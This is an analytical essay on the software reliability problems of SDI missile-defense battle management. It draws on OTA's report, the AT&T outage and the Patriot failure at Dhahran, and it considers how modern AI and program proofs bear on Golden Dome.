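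SDIO's spending did not closely follow the Eastport Study Group's priorities. In a memorandum attached to the group's report, SDIO agreed that battle management might be "the long pole in the tent", the part most likely to delay the rest. By June 1987 it had spent or planned to spend about $276 million on battle management. OTA could trace only $3.1 million of this to fault tolerance and $2.5 million to new methods of software engineering, or about 1 percent each, although some joint projects also had money from other agencies. The group had made tolerance of errors central to its case, so these small sums make SDIO's assurance that the problems were manageable less convincing.

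### Uncertainty in Moscow

Supporters also argued that the defense could help deter a Soviet first strike even if the United States could not prove that its software would work. A Soviet planner would have to destroy particular missile silos and command posts to limit American retaliation. With a defense in the way, he could not predict which of his warheads would arrive, so he would be less likely to recommend the attack. According to *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the first phase to stop at least 30 percent of the warheads in a massive strike. OTA agreed that judging whether the software would work would be as hard for the Soviet Union as for the United States.

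OTA also listed reasons to doubt the value of this extra uncertainty. Soviet planners already knew some of their missiles would fail, and many people thought the threat of retaliation deterred them well enough. The United States could complicate their plans more cheaply, for example by making its missiles mobile. If the Soviet Union built a defense too, American planners would face the same uncertainty about U.S. retaliation.

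Soviet leaders might also be more certain than American leaders about whether the defense would work. OTA gave the example of a saboteur among the programmers who plants an error in the software. Soviet leaders would then know that the defense would fail, while the Americans still trusted it. Any secret countermeasure in which the Soviets had high confidence would give them the same advantage.

OTA had conceded that the risk of failure might be acceptable in phase one because little would depend on the defense, but such a defense would probably add little to deterrence. The argument from uncertainty is weakest for the later phases, when the United States would depend more on the defense working.

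### The report in the press and at the Heritage Foundation

The press made OTA's finding sound stronger than it was. The Los Angeles Times changed "significant probability" to "likely" and reported that OTA thought the necessary software probably could not "be produced in the foreseeable future". In the published report, OTA attributed a similar view to "others" and added that no new development in software engineering had yet contradicted it. The newspaper did include OTA's more favorable remarks, including that much of the research was in the national interest.

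In their letter to the Post, Gibbons and Abrahamson said only that a significant probability of failure was not the same as a likelihood. The Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* made the finding sound weaker, taking the letter to mean that failure was theoretically possible but that the "chances are remote". OTA's explanation of the term, "large enough to take seriously", does not support that reading.

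In the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), the defense consultant Robert Jarrell answered OTA on the software. He relied mainly on the Eastport proposal and on Brilliant Pebbles, a newer plan for thousands of small interceptors, each with its own computer. He wrote that most critics assumed a single central computer. This was unfair to OTA, which had discussed decentralized designs at length. Jarrell also repeated the 20 percent estimate without mentioning that OTA had been unable to examine the analysis behind it.

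Jarrell argued that the software would not be unusually large. SDIO expected a decentralized defense to need 20 to 40 million lines of code, including 4 to 6 million for battle management. By his figures, AEGIS used about 16 million lines and the North American air defense command's computers more than 46 million. His figure for AEGIS is eight times OTA's, so the two probably counted different things. OTA had warned that size is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large program can be simple and a small one very complex.

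The Heritage Foundation had better evidence in Delta 180, an SDIO experiment of September 1986 in which a spacecraft tracked a rocket in space, maneuvered toward it and destroyed it by collision. Programmers wrote about a million lines of code in six months, and the software worked perfectly the first time. This is a counterexample to the idea that complex military software never works on first use. But the software had to handle only one target, in a test SDIO had planned itself, with no enemy trying to defeat it.

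## Whether testing or artificial intelligence could settle the matter

Nobody could stage a full Soviet attack as a test, so SDIO planned to simulate one on computers. OTA agreed that engineers would need simulations at every stage, from comparing early designs to checking that the finished system was ready. But a simulation could settle whether the software could be trusted only if it closely resembled a real attack, and if someone could tell that it did.

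### The Army's simulated battles

In late 1986, researchers at the Army's Strategic Defense Command completed a set of simulated mid-course battles on six VAX 11/780 computers with shared memory. Four simulated the battle-management computers, one simulated the sensors and the ground-launched interceptors, and one simulated 32 other platforms. The program took 15 months to develop and had about 150,000 lines of code.

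The researchers compared a single central battle manager with 36 that communicated with each other and 36 that worked alone. Simulating an attack of 216 warheads took three hours with the central manager and four hours with the communicating ones. The largest simulated attack had 1,000 objects and took seven hours to run. If that run covered the full 20 minutes of mid-course flight, it was about 21 times slower than real time.

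OTA expected a real attack to include hundreds of thousands of objects. Even if the running time grew only in proportion to the number of objects, 200,000 objects would have taken the six computers 1,400 hours, or 58 days.

The researchers gave the central design 236 interceptors, the communicating design 237, and the design whose managers worked alone 660. They chose these numbers before the runs, so the results do not prove that independent managers need that many. Still, 660 is 2.8 times 236, far more than the 20 percent penalty the Eastport Study Group had estimated for the boost phase.

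Simulation experts told OTA that their main limitation was computing power. By OTA's figures, general-purpose processors had become three to four times faster every two years for about a decade. Simulating 200,000 objects in real time would take a machine about 4,200 times faster than the Army's. At that rate of improvement, such a machine was 12 to 15 years away.

### Simulating an enemy nobody had observed

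SDIO's larger plan was the National Test Bed, a network of computers that would cost an estimated $1 billion through 1992. Each computer would simulate a different aspect of the battle. Engineers could also connect a real sensor or weapon and feed it the data it would receive in a war. The first version would not simulate a full battle, but SDIO intended the Test Bed to become the main way to test the whole defense.

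Engineers could not determine whether a simulation was accurate just by running it on faster computers. They could check a simulated missile's path against real missiles and the laws of motion. To check a simulated Soviet decoy, they would have to examine a real one and watch it in operation. Specialists in naval warfare at the Naval Research Laboratory told OTA that whenever they had simulated a threat without access to the actual equipment, the equipment later surprised them.

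Nuclear explosions were another difficulty, because a burst of radiation can change a single digit in a computer's memory while the computer keeps running. OTA compared this to a wrong digit on an income tax form, which may make no difference or may spoil every later entry. Programmers had little experience with such faults, which were hard to simulate realistically enough to test a program's response.

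OTA used pilot training as an example of where simulation works. A pilot licensed to fly a DC-10 could qualify for a Boeing 747 entirely on simulated flights, but nobody would license a pilot who had never flown a real plane. By this reasoning, simulations would be most useful for small extensions of a defense that engineers already understood, and a boost-phase defense had no such predecessor.

Simulated battles could still expose bad software. Repeated failures would show that the system was not dependable, which would help developers who were willing to try building it and stop if it failed. Success would justify some confidence, but OTA saw no way to measure how much. Live tests can find further errors. When the Navy fired 20 target missiles to evaluate AEGIS aboard the USS *Ticonderoga*, it found several software errors, which cost about $450,000 to fix.

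SDIO's budget reflected its faith in simulation. Of the $275.9 million for battle management, OTA traced $42.5 million to simulations of battles and systems and $35.7 million to better simulation technology. The total, $78.2 million, was 28 percent of the battle management budget and about 31 times the $2.5 million SDIO gave to new methods of software engineering. Research on proving programs correct received $4.6 million. Simulation deserved a large share if SDIO was going to rely on it, but this spending could not provide knowledge of Soviet decoys.

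### The telephone outage of 1990

AT&T tested its long-distance network heavily, but the network still collapsed in January 1990. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, relayed an explanation from Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. In mid-December 1989 the company had loaded new software into all 114 of its long-distance switching systems. On 15 January equipment in New York developed a fault, and the switch there began a routine reset of four to six seconds that set off failures elsewhere.

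The new software had run for about a month in the conditions it was written for before the error appeared. *All Circuits are Busy Now* attributes the error to a misused "break" statement, an instruction in the C programming language that makes a program leave a block of code early. A stricter language might have exposed the mistake.

OTA had described a similar failure on the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet. In 1971 a computer with a faulty memory sent out false routing information, and because every computer on the network used the same routing method, they all sent their messages through the faulty one. Both cases support OTA's warning that a local fault can disable a whole network when all its parts run the same program, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. *All Circuits are Busy Now* calls the 1990 outage one of the few problems ever to affect AT&T's network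 so severely, and credits the company's testing and careful design with preventing many others.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot missile-defense battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, traced the failure to a timekeeping error and explained the error in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

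After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and examined only that area, called the range gate. It based this prediction on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tenth it counted. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel calculated that the relative error behind GAO's figures was only about one part in a million.

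| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in GAO's table correspond to a target moving at about 2 kilometers per second. After about 20 hours of operation the radar would be searching the wrong place, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

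The Army's engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it stayed put and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles per hour. OTA had written that acceptance tests for military software sometimes include at least 24 hours of continuous simulated use. Such a test would have revealed the problem if the simulated targets had been Scuds. Against the aircraft the Patriot was designed for, the range gate would have taken about 60 hours to shift by the same 137 meters, so the software would probably have passed.

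Use in the field did reveal the error, but the correction came too late. Israeli crews recorded data from their Patriots and found a 20 percent shift after eight hours. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

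The Patriot failure closely matches OTA's account of how software goes wrong. The Army used the system against a new enemy and in a way its designers had not expected, and a tiny error caused one battery to fail completely. But other Patriots had been restarted more often, so the same error did not disable them all at once. The Army also changed the software six times during the conflict, which would be impossible in a half-hour nuclear war.

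GAO found similar weaknesses in other military software. In a later review of the Pentagon's most important systems, it criticized unclear and changing requirements, testing against inaccurate models, and the failure to test each system as a whole.

### Missile defense after SDI

SDI's planners turned to Brilliant Pebbles, but the Clinton administration ended the program in 1993, before anyone had deployed a defense in space. OTA's forecast about the first battle was therefore never tested.

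The United States went on to build a much smaller defense. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the current system to a 1990s program that began flight-testing interceptors in 1997. According to Defense Daily, the system first intercepted a target comparable to an intercontinental missile on 30 May 2017. Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI* reports that in March 2019 two interceptors launched from California successfully engaged a target launched from Kwajalein. These tests show that software can guide an interceptor to a warhead in space, which few of SDI's critics had denied. They involved about as many missiles as the SAFEGUARD tests at Kwajalein in the 1970s, so they reveal little about managing thousands of targets.

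The fiscal year 2025 assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists five main challenges for missile defense, all unchanged from the previous year. One is to represent real and emerging threats accurately in tests. Another is to obtain a set of simulations that officials have accredited for evaluating the defense and whose limitations they understand and have documented. These problems remain even though computers are now vastly faster than the Army's six VAXes, which is good evidence for OTA's view that accurate simulations would be harder to obtain than computing power.

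President Trump revived the idea of a much larger defense in January 2025. His executive order called for several layers, including one in space, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026). A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the system, now called Golden Dome, would defend against accidental, unauthorized, rogue, "decapitation, and coercive attacks". The list does not include an all-out attack by a major nuclear power, the case OTA had to consider.

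Lieutenant General Collins told a House committee that the Missile Defense Agency, which he directs, leads Golden Dome's engineering, integration and testing. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the program's first two large tests concentrated on software and on new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June at White Sands, New Mexico. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has called command and control its "secret sauce", and a group of nine companies is guiding the work. This approach is closer to the Eastport Study Group's advice than SDI's early plans were.

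Outsiders cannot yet judge the results, because Guetlein called the tests promising but gave few details, and the Pentagon has not published the design. Officials want to run bigger and more complex tests over the next year if Congress provides the money. In November, DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that work was continuing with fiscal year 2026 funds.

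### Artificial intelligence in the battle

Some people thought that SDI would need artificial intelligence (AI). OTA considered this in Appendix A, using two definitions from Parnas. Under the broader definition, AI was the use of computers to solve problems that had previously required human intelligence. OTA replied that this covered a collection of unrelated problems, including translating English into Russian, and that nobody could assess it as a single technology.

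In the narrow sense, AI meant expert systems, programs that follow rules of thumb collected from human experts. OTA expected these to work where the rules were few, well known and consistent. It thought they were unlikely to help with battle management, because nobody knew the rules for fighting in space against an opponent who might invent new tactics. Parnas had objected in 1985 that programmers built such systems by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they found a case the old ones did not cover. The resulting programs were hard to understand or predict, which made them a poor choice for a weapon that had to work the first time.

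The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was more hopeful. It had started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 to develop machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and one of its planned demonstrations was a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. SDIO's plans for 1987, which OTA reproduced, gave the initiative a more modest role, as one of the programs that might supply fast enough processors for use in space.

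Most AI systems today learn from examples, so OTA's objection to expert systems does not apply to them directly. An engineer no longer has to write down every rule for telling a warhead from a decoy. But the engineer needs examples of enemy warheads and decoys, and for a large nuclear attack most of these would have to come from simulations. A system trained on decoys unlike the enemy's could misidentify the real ones with high confidence, and a test against the same simulations would not reveal the error.

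The demand for speed that led SDI's designers to automate the battle remains. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders expect AI to play a key role in Golden Dome's command and control. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) quoted Guetlein as saying that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program, but they consider these decisions its hardest problem and think officials have said too little about them. They expect that a person will not have time to decide on each shot.

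### Programs that write and prove programs

AI might also help people write the software before the battle. In 1988 this was usually called automatic programming, meaning that a computer would produce a program directly from a statement of what the program should do. OTA noted that the term had been in use since 1948, and it judged the technology to be well beyond the state of the art. Parnas thought the term had always been a flattering name for a more convenient programming language. Brooks saw some value in expert systems that would pass on the best programmers' experience to beginners, but he did not expect them to bring sudden, large improvements.

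OTA's technical judgment is now out of date, because AI systems can write working programs from instructions in ordinary English. But the people giving the instructions still have to know what they want the program to do.

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input without testing each one. Brooks, whom OTA quoted at length, argued that proofs took so much work that programmers had verified only a few substantial programs. He also argued that proofs could contain mistakes, and that even a perfect proof would leave the hardest part of the job, arriving at "a complete and consistent specification".

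Cleanroom, a method developed at IBM, was the most promising attempt to make proof practical. Programmers had to verify their code mathematically and could not test it themselves. A separate group then tested it statistically to estimate how often it would fail. The largest of three reported projects had 45,000 lines of code, far more than the 500-line programs Parnas had dismissed. Estimates for SDI's battle management software ran from 7 million to 60 million lines, roughly 150 to 1,300 times the size of that project. Cleanroom's supporters believed it would work at that scale, but they had not yet reported how any of the programs performed in use.

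AI has weakened Brooks's first objection, that proofs take too much work, because it can now write long proofs that would take people years. Having a computer check each step largely answers his second, that proofs can contain mistakes. For software like SDI's, engineers could try to prove that a switch recovering from a fault can never disable its neighbors, or that no interceptor launches without authority, whatever the enemy does. They could also repeat the proofs after every change, which would reduce the danger that repairs add new errors.

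The Patriot shows why the third objection is harder to answer. If the specification had required the radar to keep a Scud in view however long the system ran, an attempt to prove the software correct would have failed and exposed the faulty conversion. But if the specification had described the original task, which was to defend against aircraft for a few hours in one place, the same software could have been correctly proved to meet it, and the battery at Dhahran would still have missed the Scud.

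A specification for missile defense would also have to state how warheads differ from decoys. AI might help by searching the specification for gaps and contradictions, or by suggesting countermeasures that the designers had overlooked. But someone would still have to observe the enemy's weapons to find out whether the specification matched them.
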